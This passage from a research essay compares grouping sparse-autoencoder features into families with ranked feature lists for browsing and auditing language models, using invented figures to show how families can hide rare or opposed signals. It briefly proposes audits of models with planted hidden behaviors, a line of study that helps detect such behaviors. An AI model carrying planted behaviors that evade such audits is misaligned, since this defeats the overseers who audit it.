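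The formatting experiments come closest to showing a need for families. When the researchers used SAE features to detect one style, such as bold text, the intervention affected other styles less than most alternatives did, but it also reduced formatting less overall. They suggest that the dictionary has separate features for bold in Markdown and bold in LaTeX, so a few features can't catch every case. A family of all the "bold" features might catch every case, though it could lose some precision, and the researchers didn't test one.

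The audit did not include a test of whether the 814 clusters improved it. The R² of 0.9 shows that shifts in the data carry over to the model, but there is no equivalent figure for single features or for random groups of the same sizes. Using clusters also excluded features outside the retained clusters from the test, and the viewer hides clusters with fewer than ten features by default. In a 300-token answer, a feature counts only if it activates on at least four tokens, so a feature that fires once, on the decisive word, is left out.

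### Supernodes in circuit tracing

Researchers now routinely group features into families in circuit tracing, where they estimate how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output. The result is an attribution graph, with features as nodes and estimated influences as links. A graph can have hundreds of features, so researchers merge those that play the same role into a family called a supernode. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one supernode might stand for Texas and another for saying "Austin". *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours.

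They automated this with GPT-5 mini, which describes each feature from example texts and the tokens it promotes, groups the 50 most influential features, and assigns the rest in batches. A last pass merges duplicates and drops irrelevant groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one.

The groups depend on the prompt. In the Dallas example, the instructions allow features for several neighboring states to merge while Texas stays separate. A supernode therefore has to make sense in only one computation, so supernodes are much easier to find than families that suit every use of a dictionary.

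Patel and colleagues compared their groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. They gave a language model a summary of each group and tested whether it could pick the group's member out of ten feature descriptions, and the five texts out of ten that activate the group.

| Grouping | Finding the member | Finding the texts | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| By GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
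| By GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| At random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

The test with descriptions favors GPT-5 mini, which formed its groups from descriptions. The two kinds of group do about equally well on the test with texts, which is a good result at a cost of a few cents.

The method found a supernode for the intermediate step (Texas, in the Dallas question) in 97 of 100 similar questions. Switching these supernodes off made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. But on arithmetic, the groups were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found. The researchers also annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and had a language model pick ten for people to read. Two were interesting, including one in which features for rivers were active before the model being studied wrote a river's name.

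*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) includes a control that family studies could copy. The main experiment suppresses the features for one concept and amplifies those for another. The control repeats this with the most influential features in the graph, matched for total influence, to check that the grouping itself matters.

Supernodes can also mix features that push the output in opposite directions. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with a model's own neurons instead of SAE features. They described each neuron by the input tokens that drive it and the output tokens it promotes. When they clustered the neurons on both descriptions together using standard methods, 10% to 23% of the pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output.

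They calculated the two similarities separately, set any negative value to zero, and combined them with the harmonic mean, 2ac/(a + c). If two neurons have an input similarity a of 0.9 and an output similarity c of 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. With this score, the share of opposed pairs fell to 0.1% or less. On the Dallas prompt, switching off a cluster for Dallas and Texas reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. Switching off a cluster that suppresses southern capitals raised it to 98.4%, and a cluster that mixed the two kinds of neuron would have hidden both effects.

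### What families gain

The numbers in this part and the next are invented. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 preferred answers, 10,000 rejected ones and a dictionary of 60,000 features. A clustering algorithm has put 48,000 of the features into 800 families and left 12,000 unassigned. For each feature, the auditor compares how many preferred and rejected answers activate it, and divides the difference by its standard error to get a score.

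Families save a lot of reading when browsing. At ten seconds per label, reading the whole dictionary takes 167 hours. Reading 800 family summaries at 30 seconds each takes under seven hours, and opening ten families of 60 features adds 100 minutes. The saving matters much less for auditing, because the auditor can rank the features by score and read the top 300 labels in 50 minutes.

**Splitting** a feature can make it harder to spot. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for flattery, which fires on 5% of preferred answers and 3% of rejected ones, giving it a score of 7.2. A larger dictionary splits it into ten features that never fire on the same answer, each firing on 0.5% of preferred answers and 0.3% of rejected ones. Each now scores only 2.2, and about 750 of 60,000 unrelated features would score at least that high by chance. If the ten are grouped into a family and an answer counts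 when any member fires, the rates return to 5% and 3% and the score returns to 7.2.

**Weak signals.** Suppose a family has 20 related but distinct features, for things like warm greetings and praise for the question. Each fires on 2.3% of preferred answers and 2.0% of rejected ones, for a score of about 1.5. If the features fire independently, their average has a score of 6.5, because averaging 20 independent results multiplies the score by √20. But if every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the score is only 3.0, and about one of 800 unrelated families would score that high by chance.

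Families built from joint firing therefore gain less from pooling than one might expect, because their members repeat some of the same evidence. Testing 800 families instead of 60,000 features doesn't make up for this, because it lowers the score needed to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% only from about 4.9 to about 4.0.

### What families can hide

Averaging scores over a family can hide a rare but important feature. Suppose a family has 50 medical features. One fires only on advice to take a dangerous dose, which appears in 60 preferred answers and no rejected ones. Its score is 7.8, near the top of any ranked list of features. The other 49 each fire on 5% of both kinds of answer, so the family's average difference is only 0.012 percentage points, with a score of about 0.3. The auditor would have no reason to open the family, and a summary such as "medical advice" would be accurate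 but wouldn't help them find the feature.

If the dangerous-dose feature is among the 12,000 that joined no family, an auditor won't find it by reading all 800 family summaries. Reading the leftover labels would take 33 hours, but ranking them by score and reading the top 100 would take 17 minutes. An auditor who uses families should always read those 100 labels as well.

A family's average score can hide features with opposite effects. Suppose a family about refusals has ten features for turning down dangerous requests and ten for turning down harmless ones. The first ten each fire on 8% of preferred answers and 5% of rejected ones, and the other ten do the reverse. Each feature scores either 8.6 or −8.6, so the family's average is zero, even though training on this data would push the model to refuse dangerous requests more often and harmless ones less often.

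Showing each family's strongest member next to its average would avoid most of this. Adding up the squares of the members' scores would also help. For the refusal family, the sum is about 1,500, where 20 unrelated features would give about 20. Both checks take little extra work because the auditor has already calculated the single-feature scores. For auditing, I would rank single features first and use families to organize the results and to look for signals too weak to see in single features.

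### Features that the dictionary lacks

Neither a feature list nor a set of families can show what the dictionary failed to learn. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary, which left around 13 without a feature they could find. Their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% of it is missing from both lists and families.

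One advantage of families is that they can make missing features easier to notice. Someone who opens a family of 19 boroughs may notice that Camden is missing, whereas a ranked list doesn't indicate what should be on it. A feature missing from a family may still be in the dictionary, as the May feature in GPT-2 Small showed, so the natural next step is a text search for the missing item.

Labels can be missing too. The toolkit's developers used a Goodfire SAE with 65,536 features but found descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest this may be because Goodfire removed many harmful features, the ones some auditors would most want to find.

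### The comparison nobody has run

No published study seems to have compared families with feature lists in a controlled test with people. The Diplomacy experiment tested whether people could use descriptions of families, but not whether a tool built on families works better than one built on lists.

Twelve students who already knew something about SAEs evaluated *ConceptViz*. They gave the map an average of 4.5 out of 5 for helping them understand how features are distributed, though people often rate a new tool highly when its makers have just shown it to them. The students had no other tool to compare it with, and the published results are ratings and comments, not success rates or times.

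Kerrigan and colleagues tried SAEfarer's ranked lists with five PhD students, also without a comparison. Three students wanted to study groups of related features or features that fire together, and one of the three wanted groups associated with the model's errors. This shows some demand for families among people who have just worked with lists. One student also said in an interview that the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs", which applies to every tool.

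A decisive study would give people the same dictionary, labels and time limit, and vary only the tool. One version would have a ranked list with text search, another would add families to the list, and a third would instead add random groups of the same sizes, named by the same language model. Without the third version, researchers couldn't tell whether any benefit came from the families themselves or just from seeing the features in smaller portions.

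For auditing, the participants could investigate models with planted behaviors, such as those in *AuditBench*. The main results would be how often they name the right behavior, how long they take and how many false accusations they make. Some of the behaviors should depend on a single rare feature and others on many weak ones, since families probably help with one kind and hurt with the other. About 95 audits per tool would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 40% to 60%. With three tools, this would take 24 people auditing 12 models each, or somewhat more to allow for differences in skill.

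For browsing, participants could explore a dictionary for half an hour and then say whether it has features for each of 40 concepts, half of which it lacks. This would measure how accurately they understood what the dictionary contains, rather than whether they enjoyed the map.

An AI agent could do the auditing half much sooner. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each of 56 models with each tool, or 896 audits per tool, and have released the models and the agent. Someone would only need to add a tool with families and one with random groups. The results might not carry over to people, because an agent can read thousands of labels without tiring and so gains less from a shorter list.
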